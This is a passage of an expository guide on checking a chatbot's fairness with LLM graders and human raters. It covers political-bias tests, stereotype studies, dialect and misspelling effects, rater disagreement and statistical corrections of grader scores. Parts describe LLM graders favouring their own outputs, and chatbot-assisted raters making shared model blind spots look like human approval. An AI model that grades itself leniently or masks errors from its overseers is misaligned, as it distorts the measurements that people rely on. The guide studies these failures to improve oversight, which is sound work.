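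An operator can turn some fairness questions into comparisons of facts that software can extract, such as whether the chatbot refused, what salary it suggested and which diplomas the CV lists. In four of Kumar and colleagues' seven tasks, the model had to choose from a list, so simple text matching could identify its choice. The researchers checked 200 of those results by hand and found 98.5% correct.

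### Two published tests of political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic have published the criteria they use to grade political bias. Although these tests measure political neutrality, they show what detailed criteria look like and how a company can check its grader. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores each reply on its own, while Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares replies to opposing requests.

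| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | about 500, covering 100 topics from five political angles | 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics |
| Criteria | dismissing the user's view; amplifying the user's slant; stating political opinions as its own; one-sided coverage; unjustified refusal | equally helpful replies to both sides; acknowledging opposing views; refusal |
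| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Check on the grader | reference answers | other models as graders |

Under OpenAI's criteria, one-sided coverage doesn't count as bias if the user asked for one side, and a refusal doesn't count if OpenAI's rules justify it. Anthropic's design accepts a one-sided essay as long as the model argues the other side equally well on request, so it needs no exception for persuasive essays. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

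#### OpenAI's check

OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate the objectivity it wanted, and used them first to develop the criteria and then to check the grader's scores. The check therefore shows that the grader follows OpenAI's idea of objectivity, but not that other people share it. OpenAI's post gives no rate of agreement with human raters.

Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, and even the reference answers scored above 0. The worst scores for two older models were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Without the reference answers' score for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of a score of 0.1 is due to bias and how much to the grader's strictness.

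OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of live traffic and estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. False alarms would make the true rate lower than the estimate, but missed cases would make it higher. The estimate also counts replies unrelated to politics, such as recipes and computer code. If one reply in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01% of all replies would be 1% of the political ones.

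#### Anthropic's check

Anthropic had other models grade a subsample. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed with one another only 85% of the time.

These percentages make agreement look stronger than it is, because most pairs pass. The six models that Anthropic tested scored between 66% and 97% on even-handedness, with an average of about 90%. Two graders who each pass 90% of pairs at random will agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for agreement by chance. It is 0 when graders agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. With 92% agreement and a 90% pass rate, kappa would be (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. The true value depends on how many pairs in the subsample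 passed.

Anthropic also compared the overall scores that different graders gave to the models. For even-handedness, the correlation between Sonnet 4.5's scores and GPT-5's was 0.86. One very low score (Llama 4's 66%) can produce most of such a correlation, so it supports the broad ranking but is little evidence about the order of the top four models, which lay within three points of one another. More importantly, comparing graders can't detect an error they share.

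### Faults that no single output contains

The largest study of such errors is *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), in which 23 models wrote roughly 650,000 short stories in 10 languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, such as religion or income level, and one of 36 situations, such as a job interview, and the model invented the rest. Three language models then read each story and recorded the character's other traits, and the researchers counted which traits occurred together.

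Suppose that 4% of all characters work in finance, but 12% of Jewish characters do. The ratio of the second figure to the first, called the lift, is 3. Le Jeune and colleagues kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. Each model wrote 360 stories for each trait, so in this invented example about 43 Jewish characters would work in finance, compared with an expected 14. A grader that read those 43 stories one at a time would pass them all, because none would be objectionable on its own.

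The researchers found 1,580 different associations and had people rate how harmful each was. Each of the 23 models produced 20 to 45 that the raters considered harmful. Twelve models linked Jewish characters with finance, and all 23 linked non-binary characters with the arts. Yet recent models do almost perfectly on older tests that ask them to recognise a stereotype. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7% on one. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two languages, so testing only in English would miss many of them.

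This method also makes grading easier, because the grader only has to record what a text contains, and fairness is judged later from the totals. The employment service could have the chatbot draft a CV from the same work history 200 times under women's names and 200 times under men's, use a language model to extract the years of experience and the job titles, and compare the two sets. Extraction errors can still distort the result if they are more common for one group. Le Jeune and colleagues checked their extraction by hand only in English and French.

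### Harms that graders underrate

The 23 models also rated the associations, using the same five-point scale as a panel of 247 people in the UK. The two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.62, so models and people ranked the associations in a broadly similar order but often disagreed about individual ones.

The disagreement varied with the attribute involved. Models rated associations involving gender 0.12 points more harmful than people did. They rated associations involving age, religion, immigration status, education, employment status and income, among others, 0.13 to 0.31 points less harmful. These differences are small on a five-point scale, but they can move a borderline case below a threshold.

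After allowing for some models being stricter overall, the researchers found much the same pattern in American, European and Chinese models. Adding a second grader from another supplier would therefore probably not remove it. The panel came from one country and was 90% White, so a different panel might produce a different list. The list is still worrying for the employment service, because its users are out of work and many have little education or a low income. Those three traits were also among the ones involved in the most harmful associations, so the models were worst at grading where checking was most needed.

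### Misspelt text

Graders can also react to how a text looks. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took 3,822 answers to questions that invite a stereotype. In one example, two employees work a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. A neutral answer is that there isn't enough information, and a biased one picks a person. Four language models judged each answer twice, once in its original form and once with typing errors in about 30% of the longer words.

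| Grader | Neutral verdicts that became "biased" | "Biased" verdicts that became neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B (2026) | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 30 | 24 |

Ryu and colleagues suggest that labeling an answer neutral requires understanding all of it, while a single name that is still recognizable can be enough for a grader to label the answer as picking someone. Adding informal spelling and removing punctuation made the weaker graders worse. Errors were most common for religion and disability and least common for gender, so an operator who tested a grader only on gender would underestimate how often it makes errors in the other categories.

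The experiment is limited because the typing errors were artificial and the researchers didn't check whether people still read the answers the same way, or whether the person picked was the one the stereotype would suggest. The two newest graders also did fairly well, and for GPT-5.4 the two kinds of change nearly cancelled out.

A chatbot's replies rarely contain misspellings, but the user's message may, and the grader usually reads both. If misspellings there had the same effect, which Ryu and colleagues didn't test, a grader like Llama-3.1-8B would turn about 11% of its neutral verdicts on less fluent writers into flags. The service would then report a disparity that existed only in its grader. The service can test for this by adding misspellings to user messages in conversations that people have already judged acceptable and counting how many verdicts change.

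### Dialect

Typing errors and dialect are different problems, as Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, showed with the filters that screen requests to image generators. They had a language model rewrite 4,616 prompts in five varieties of English, giving 23,080 pairs with the same content. Two of the filters erred in opposite directions. NSFW-T, an open-source classifier, blocked more harmless requests in some dialects, while OpenAI's moderation service caught fewer harmful ones:

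| Variety of English | Harmless prompts that NSFW-T flagged | Harmful prompts that OpenAI's service caught |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 25.4% |

An average over all five dialects would hide much of this, since NSFW-T flagged fewer harmless prompts in Jamaican English than in standard English. To test whether the filters were reacting to any unusual text, Kim and colleagues added typing errors to the standard prompts until a language-processing model rated them as far from the original as the dialect versions were. The errors barely changed NSFW-T's rate of false flags, so something about the dialects themselves must have raised it.

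The researchers then retrained the kind of classifier behind NSFW-T. Trained on standard English alone, it was 95% accurate on average but only 68% accurate for the worst-served group. Training it on equal amounts of all six varieties removed the gap, and even 1% of dialect examples brought the average gap in false flags below 0.2 points. These results are encouraging, but the same language model wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, and no native speakers checked them, so real speech would probably be harder to classify.

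Reward models, the graders that developers use to train chatbots to produce high-scoring replies, show a similar weakness. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of replies for which the preferred one was known. When software had translated the texts into the dialect the paper calls African American Language, the models picked the preferred reply less often, by an average of four percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

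All 17 graders also gave higher scores to the original texts than to the translations. But on texts that people had written, only six scored the mainstream version significantly higher, and nine scored the African American version higher. Some of the apparent bias against the dialect may therefore have been a response to clumsy machine translation. The loss of accuracy matters more for monitoring, but Mire and colleagues measured it only on translated text, so it needs to be confirmed on text from real speakers.

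### Grading one's own outputs

Language models tend to grade their own outputs too leniently. Pombal and colleagues measured this self-preference by having 12 models both write and grade outputs. They used instruction-following and programming tests for which software can determine the correct verdict, such as whether a text contains any commas. When an output failed a criterion, some graders were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written the output themselves.

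GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to do so on the programming test, but 97% of its verdicts there were correct, so the ratio compares rare mistakes. On a test of medical advice, self-preference shifted total scores by up to 10 points out of 100, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4.

Self-preference was worst in pairwise comparison, the format that fairness testers need most. It was also stronger for criteria that describe a fault than for those that describe a merit, and most fairness criteria describe faults. A majority vote of five graders from different model families reduced it but did not eliminate it. Not all models favour themselves, however. In *UDA* (2025), graders ranged from underrating their own answers by 38% to overrating them by 90%.

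A grader that is equally lenient towards a chatbot's replies to men and to women won't create a false disparity, but it will understate a real one. If it catches only 60% of unfair replies and raises no false alarms, it will measure a true gap of 5 points as 3. Self-preference can also mislead an operator who is choosing between suppliers. OpenAI's political-bias test could have this problem, because GPT-5 thinking graded its own answers as well as those of older models. Anthropic's grader also graded its own answers, but it rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 slightly more even-handed than itself. The employment service should choose a grader from a different family than its chatbot's model. This deals with self-preference but not the blind spots that models from all suppliers share.

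### Where graders agree with people

Some graders come close to human agreement on fairness, and Kumar and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this. They sent seven models about 45,000 prompts covering seven tasks and nine kinds of bias, including caste and accent. The results depended heavily on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the stereotyped answer 16% of the time when asked which of two sentences about different groups was more plausible, but 87% of the time when completing sentences about the same kinds of groups.

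Kumar and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which in their view suppresses stereotypes only when a question looks like a test of bias. Their figures support this only in part, because four of the seven models gave stereotyped answers more often, on average, in the tasks openly about bias than in the disguised ones.

GPT-5.4-mini graded responses to the three open-ended tasks. Two of the researchers independently judged 150 of the responses, and the grader's agreement with them, measured by kappa, was 0.84 for the type of response (such as a refusal or a direct answer) and 0.79 for whether it contained a stereotype. The researchers' agreement with each other was 0.87, so on this evidence the grader was nearly as good as another human grader.

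These results are much better than the 0.62 in *StereoTales* or the low agreement on Hispanic and White names in OpenAI's name study, although correlation and kappa are different measures and can't be compared directly. The tasks also differed. Kumar and colleagues' grader had to decide whether a short text matched a stereotype that the researchers had already described, with "common societal perceptions" as the standard. The models in *StereoTales* had to say how harmful an association was, which is far more a matter of opinion. The human judges differed as well, and two people who designed a test together are more likely to read its criteria the same way than 247 strangers are. This is a reason for the employment service to ask its grader whether a CV omits a diploma, and to have people judge how harmful the omission is.

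Even with this check, self-preference is still possible, because GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the seven models under test. It ranked as the least stereotyped of the seven in all three tasks that it graded, but in none of the four tasks scored by text matching. It may write fairer open-ended text than the others, or it may have graded its own responses more leniently. The 150 responses that the researchers judged include only about 21 from each model, which is too few to tell.

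## Human raters and their disagreements

The employment service can't tell from its grader's scores alone whether the grader is right. It needs people to read a few hundred of the month's outputs and judge them against the written standard. The service checks the grader against these raters' verdicts, so the raters' errors and disagreements also affect the figures it calculates from those verdicts.

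### How a rating task works

Google at first used only human ratings to test its generative models for safety. The work was slow and the results were inconsistent, because the raters had no standard definitions, as Meier-Hellstern recounts in *Responsible AI at Google Research* (2023). Google then wrote guidelines for its raters, added automated graders to handle the volume, and sent ambiguous cases to experts.

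The employment service could recruit raters through a crowdsourcing platform such as Prolific, where people do short online tasks for pay, or it could ask counsellors and former clients. Each rater gets the written criteria, with examples of outputs that pass and fail. Raters can answer "unsure" so that they don't have to guess.

Before formal rating starts, raters practise on shared examples and discuss their disagreements. For *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), a study of how language models answer psychological questionnaires, three raters received a handbook of definitions and rated 20 practice items at a joint meeting. The study excluded those items from its results.

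Several people, usually three to five, judge each output without seeing one another's answers, and the operator combines their ratings by majority vote or by averaging. The operator also needs a rule for disputed outputs. For *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), three researchers rated how demanding each test question was. If their ratings differed by two points or more, they discussed the question until they agreed. Otherwise, the majority decided. Raters can correct misreadings through discussion, but they can also persuade a lone dissenter to give up a sincere view, so the operator should keep everyone's original rating.

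### Measuring agreement

Raters, like graders, can agree often simply because they pass nearly everything, so the service should calculate Cohen's kappa. If *p*ₒ is the share of outputs on which two raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them flags an output, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Suppose two raters judge 200 CVs:

| | Rater B: unfair | Rater B: acceptable | Total |
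|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: unfair** | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| **Rater A: acceptable** | 5 | 188 | 193 |
| **Total** | 7 | 193 | 200 |

The two raters agree on 190 of 200 CVs, or 95%. But each flags only 3.5% of them, so by chance they would agree on 0.035² + 0.965², or 93.2%. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.932) ÷ (1 − 0.932), or about 0.26. If each rater had flagged half the CVs, the same 95% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.90.

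The low value points to a real problem here, because when one rater flagged a CV, the other agreed in only two cases out of seven. The raters agree on what is acceptable but not on what is unfair, and the service needs them to recognise unfair CVs.

Kappa can also fall when nothing is wrong with the raters. In *TS-Skill* (2026), ten experts reviewed test questions written by three language models. The share of questions that at least 80% of the reviewers accepted rose from 87.9% for the weakest model to 97.1% for the strongest. But Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that allows for more than two raters and for missing ratings, fell from 0.246 to −0.011, which is no better than chance. The reviewers found so little to reject in the strongest model's questions that a few scattered objections determined alpha. The service should therefore publish the whole table, or at least how often raters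 agreed on flagged outputs and on acceptable ones, next to any kappa.

Kappa values are often low on subjective tasks. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites kappas of 0.27 for labelling emotions and 0.46 for labelling hate speech. The kappa of 0.87 between the two researchers who checked Kumar and colleagues' grader is unusually high by comparison.

### Errors or differences of opinion

Researchers disagree about how to handle low agreement between raters. The traditional view is that each item has one correct label, which raters sometimes miss, so averaging several ratings cancels out the mistakes. This has worked well for many tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2008 which found that the pooled judgements of non-experts could match the quality of expert ones.

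The opposing view is that people often disagree because they see the item differently, and that a majority vote discards this information. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a research review, even calls majority voting "a primary site of demographic discrimination". One argument for this view is that disagreement can persist as researchers collect more ratings. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) notes this for a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. If the disagreement came only from random mistakes, more ratings should give one answer a clear lead.

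In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) checked whether raters disagreed because they were careless. They reanalysed 20,148 posts, each of which three crowd workers had labelled hateful, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed about nearly half the posts. They had also highlighted the words that led them to their label. In 58% of cases where one worker called a post hateful and another called it offensive, at least half of the words highlighted by either worker were highlighted by both. Some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. People who misread a post would be unlikely to agree this closely, so many of these workers probably read the post the same way but had different thresholds for calling it hateful. With only three raters per post and no information about them, Muhumuza and colleagues couldn't tell whether these thresholds varied between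 groups or just between individuals, and they accept that some of the disagreements could be mistakes.

Their results also show why a majority label is a poor test of a grader. A classifier trained on the majority labels had an overall accuracy of 69%, but it matched those labels for about 80% of the posts on which all three workers had agreed and for only 58% of the disputed ones.

Much of the dispute goes away once an operator decides what the ratings are for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive rating, in which everyone applies one written standard, from descriptive rating, in which people give their own views. Disagreement in a prescriptive task usually means that a rater made a mistake or that the standard is unclear, while in a descriptive task it is part of the result. The employment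 service needs prescriptive rating to check whether a CV omits a diploma, and descriptive rating to learn whether people find a piece of advice demeaning. If it combined the two in a single question, it could not interpret the answers.

### How much a rater's identity matters

An early study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), found that raters' beliefs mattered more than their race. In the study, 641 people in the United States rated 15 short posts. Black raters scored the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and White raters scored them 3.59. These ratings correlated much more strongly with raters' scores on a scale of racist beliefs (−0.51). More conservative raters were also more likely to find posts in African American English offensive. A second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, had similar results. A panel can therefore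 be racially balanced and still lean towards one set of beliefs.

Google researchers and academic partners later built a larger dataset, DICES, to study disagreement about chatbots. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people from different ethnic and age groups judge the same 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The raters' majority verdict differed from that of Google's safety experts on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the experts saw a problem and the majority did not, and in 4% it was the other way round. A verdict can therefore depend on which panel an operator asks, though the study doesn't show which side was right.

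A successor study, DIVE, used images. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 637 people in 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and collected 20 to 30 or more ratings for each of 1,000 images. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher harm score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For women compared with men, it was 0.55. When raters estimated how harmful other people would find the image, the figures fell to 0.53 and 0.52, so an operator that asks for such estimates will see less of the difference between groups.

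These average differences are small, but they changed some verdicts. Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary panels by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 images concerning bias, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups would each have flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the other raters would have passed. The researchers had favoured images on which earlier raters disagreed, so the share among ordinary outputs is probably lower.

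*Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed four datasets of harmful language. In two of them, no rater characteristic had a detectable effect on its own. Identity did matter in combination with the text. In one dataset, for example, hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'. When the researchers split the raters of another dataset into two similar halves, only about half the effects appeared in both. Their method is designed to shrink small effects towards zero, so it could miss differences as small as the averages in DIVE. Still, the results suggest that a pattern found in one panel may not hold for a whole group.

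Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, found that ethnicity and gender helped explain why raters split into camps, although the effect for African American raters had opposite signs in two of the datasets. Some splits didn't match any possible grouping of the raters. Members of the same community also disagree, as *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) points out about reclaimed slurs, so a single rater from a minority can't speak for the whole group.

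### How a majority outvotes the group concerned

Suppose a chatbot advises a woman returning from parental leave to apply for jobs below her qualifications. Suppose also that 30% of the raters have returned from parental leave themselves, and that 80% of them consider the advice unfair, compared with 20% of the other raters. Then 38% of all raters (0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20%) consider it unfair, so a majority vote passes the advice even though most of the raters who have returned from parental leave object to it.

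The table shows how likely a majority of five raters is to flag the advice if the service draws them at random from different pools:

| Share of the pool from the group concerned | Share of the pool that objects | Chance that at least three of five raters object |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38% | 28% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 80% | 94% |

Adding raters makes the result worse, because a larger panel outvotes the minority more reliably. With 101 raters from the 70/30 pool, the chance of a majority against the advice drops below 1%. Averaging removes random error, but the minority's view here isn't an error.

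*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups considered some items unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, give the example of older adults, whose views on ageing can differ from those of crowd workers, most of whom are younger. An employment service that recruited its raters from a crowdsourcing platform could easily miss advice that is unfair to people in their late fifties.

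#### Remedies and what they cost

A balanced panel is the simplest remedy, but as the table shows, it can turn a likely pass into a roughly even chance of passing or failing. Recruiting equal numbers also takes longer when a group is rare on the platform, and there are many ways to define the groups. DIVE needed 30 groups to cover every combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities.

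Reporting the results by rater group solves the voting problem, because the service would see 80% next to 20% instead of a single verdict. But each group needs enough raters. With three raters from the group concerned, the margin of error around 80% is about 45 percentage points. With ten, it is about 25, which is small enough to tell 80% from 20%. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos point out that pooling the ratings of many outputs doesn't always help, because groups can disagree in opposite directions on different outputs, and the differences then cancel.

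Different groups of raters may also use the same scale differently. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes a picture of a stubbed toe that East Asian men typically scored 2 for harm and East Asian women scored 4, the top of the scale. Ratings of one image can't show whether the women found it more harmful or just used higher numbers. A yes-or-no question about whether an output is acceptable avoids part of this problem but loses information about severity.

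Experts know the subject and the rules, but they cost more and don't necessarily agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts rated answers about mental health, and only 27% of the variation in their scores came from differences between the answers. The rest came from disagreement among the experts and measurement error. They disagreed most on the highest-stakes items, partly because they followed different clinical approaches. Experts can also share blind spots. Raters trained in safety policy had judged the DIVE images earlier, and they passed many of the bias images that the diverse panel considered harmful.

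A panel from the affected community can recognise harms that others miss, but its members have to read the material most likely to hurt them. Muhumuza and colleagues, who recommend such panels for hateful content, say operators must at least pay panel members properly, let them opt in after a clear warning, and offer mental-health support. Someone also has to decide who represents the community, which is hard when people in it disagree.

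Researchers have tried to predict how a group would rate a text without asking it each time. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) trained a model on individual raters' past judgements. It was 22% better than a simpler model at predicting the average rating of the group that a text targeted. Asking a language model to play the part of a group member works less well. When Rastogi and colleagues did this with a small Gemma model, its scores had a correlation of only about 0.23 with the real raters' scores, though larger models may do better. For now, these predictions could help the service choose which outputs to send to a group, but they are too inaccurate to replace the group's own judgement.

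### How many raters an output needs

An operator with a fixed budget has to choose between rating more outputs and collecting more ratings of each. Research findings conflict on which is better. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that using fewer items with more ratings each could make comparisons between models more reproducible. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were more stable when raters judged twice as many documents once each.

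How many ratings each item needs depends on what the operator wants to know. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used existing ratings to simulate comparisons between two models, one slightly worse than the other, and looked for the cheapest way to tell them apart. The best number of ratings per item ranged from 1, for majority-vote accuracy on a set of toxic comments, to between 40 and 100, for measures that compare the full spread of opinion on the DICES conversations.

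The simulation also showed that more ratings are needed when the same people rate many items. A strict rater is strict every time, so 20 ratings from one person aren't 20 independent opinions. Once Pandita and colleagues allowed for this, the number of ratings needed to compare accuracy on the toxic comments rose from 500 to 2,500.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that having more than 20 raters per item did little to improve the attribution of disagreement to groups of raters. The employment service could therefore have three trained raters check 300 outputs against its factual criteria, and have 20 people, half of them from the group concerned, say whether they find each of 100 of the more contentious outputs unfair. The two tasks would require 2,900 ratings in total.

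### Cost, fatigue and exposure

Raters in DIVE received $22.50 for a task of about 50 images that took 37 minutes on average, or roughly $36 an hour. The median DICES conversation took two minutes to rate. At these rates, the service's 2,900 ratings would take 97 hours a month and cost about $3,500, excluding platform fees and staff time. Having five people rate all 13,600 texts would take nearly 2,300 hours and cost over $80,000.

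Long tasks also wear people out. At the median speed, 350 DICES conversations take almost twelve hours to rate. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for poor work, mainly people who had been suspiciously fast or had given every conversation the same label. Treating identical labels as a sign of poor work is risky in fairness research, because someone who passes everything may sincerely see nothing wrong. The researchers say they need better ways to tell careless ratings from sincere disagreement. Repeating a few outputs later in the task is a fairer check, since it tests whether raters give the same output the same label twice.

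To limit fatigue and distress, DIVE showed raters the prompt before the image, let them skip the image, and encouraged breaks in its instructions. CVs are rarely upsetting, but the service's red team may produce abusive text, and its ordinary raters should be warned before they see any.

### Missing knowledge

Careful raters can still lack the knowledge to judge an output. A salary suggestion of €38,000 can look reasonable to a rater who doesn't know local pay. In DICES, raters first reported whether they understood the conversation and were familiar with its topic. An operator can use these answers to set aside uninformed ratings.

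Language causes similar problems. Knowing the writer's dialect helped raters in the tweet-labelling experiment that Sabadin and colleagues cite, but group labels may mislead people, as they misled GPT-4o in OpenAI's name study. The service could tell raters that a user is a non-native speaker when they interpret the user's message, but hide group labels when they compare two replies.

Jobseekers who are less fluent in the national language know best whether the chatbot's advice is usable, but they may struggle to notice when a CV reads badly. The service could ask them to rate the advice and ask counsellors to rate the wording.

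### Raters who use chatbots

Some raters paste the task into a chatbot and return its answer. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had seen workers use language models. The true share may be higher, since 60% of those with more than five years' experience reported it. Nine respondents said they had used AI to fill in the survey.

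The researchers usually noticed AI use because the text sounded like AI or arrived too fast. Most of those affected had expected the problem, but five of the ten who expected it and took no precautions didn't know what to do. Common precautions were warnings, attention checks and blocking copy and paste, but none of these stops a determined worker with a second device.

The survey concerned written answers, but a rater who only clicks "fair" or "unfair" leaves no writing style that could reveal the use of a chatbot. Chatbot answers could harm a fairness monitor more than random clicking, which lowers the agreement between raters and grader enough for someone to notice. When raters use a chatbot, agreement rises because one language model is checking another, and problems that both models miss appear to have human approval. The service could plant outputs that several models are known to misjudge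 and watch for raters who make the same mistakes, or have some raters work on site and compare their verdicts with those of the others.

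## Correcting automated scores with human labels

The raters' verdicts on the check sample show how often the employment service's grader is wrong. The service can use these verdicts to correct the grader's totals, although it still won't know which of the unchecked verdicts are mistakes. The two main ways to make the correction both need a margin of error that reflects how few outputs people have checked.

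### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

A grader's flags consist of the unfair outputs it catches and the acceptable outputs it flags by mistake. If θ is the true rate of unfair outputs, then

flagged rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The service's grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and it flagged 13.5% of outputs. The formula gives a true rate of (0.135 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.035 ÷ 0.70 = 5%.

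Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model graders and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty from both the graded outputs and the check sample.

Statisticians call the denominator Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags acceptable outputs as often as unfair ones. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. With a J of 0.2, for example, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes an error of five points in the corrected rate.

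### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, takes the flagged rate and subtracts the grader's average error on the check sample. A false alarm counts as +1, a missed unfair output as −1 and a correct verdict as 0. The method doesn't need sensitivity or specificity.

Suppose the service grades 10,000 outputs and its raters check 400 of them, drawn at random. They find 20 unfair and 380 acceptable. The grader missed 4 of the 20 and wrongly flagged 38 of the 380, so it overstates the unfair rate by (38 − 4) ÷ 400, or 8.5 percentage points. Subtracting that from the grader's flag rate of 13.5% gives a corrected rate of 5%.

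A worse grader makes the method's intervals wider but not invalid, according to *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026). In the paper's test on 568 conversations with AI assistants, a grader overestimated the share of risky conversations by 13 percentage points, yet intervals corrected with 100 expert labels contained the true rate about as often as they should.

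A tuned version, PPI++, also decides how much weight to give the grader:

estimate = raters' rate on the check sample + λ × (flagged rate in bulk − flagged rate on the check sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the ordinary method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the grader's verdicts. The best λ, about 0.27 in this example, depends on how closely the grader's verdicts correlate with the raters'.

### Which estimate is most precise

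All the corrections give 5% here, but their 95% margins of error differ widely:

| Estimate | Result | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's raw rate | 13.5% | ±0.7 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 5% | ±4.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5% | ±3.1 points |
| Raters' 400 labels alone | 5% | ±2.1 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 5% | ±1.9 points |

The raw rate has the smallest margin of error but is centered on the wrong value. Two of the three corrections are less precise than ignoring the grader and counting the unfair outputs among the 400.

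The three corrections rank in the same order beyond this example. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as the sensitivity and specificity formula, and that for yes-or-no verdicts no standard method beats the tuned version. They also tried the methods on people's votes between pairs of chatbots, using 40 to 50 human labels per pair. The 90% intervals for a chatbot's share of the votes were 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned version and 76 to 96 points wide with the formula, so the widest covered almost the whole range from 0 to 100%.

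A corrected score can be more precise than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone, depending on the grader's accuracy and how common the fault is. Lee and colleagues calculate that when about half the outputs are faulty, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 85% on both for the correction to improve precision. When 5% are faulty, it needs more than about 96%. None of the seven graders they tested on chatbot votes met this condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

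*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with eight models that checked one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Only 6 of the 56 pairings would have saved human labels, even under favourable assumptions. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it would have taken four times as many labels as direct checking. It accepted too many wrong answers, but its overall accuracy was still high because most of GPT-5.5's answers were right. The paper compared the formula only with direct checking, so its result doesn't rule out savings from tuned prediction-powered inference.

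*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) finds that, as a rule of thumb, the tuned version reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true labels. The squared correlation for the employment service's grader is 0.20, so its 400 labels give about the same precision as 500 labels would without the grader. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and considers a grader below 0.2 too poor to use. The service's grader is at that lower limit, even though it is correct about nearly 90% of outputs.

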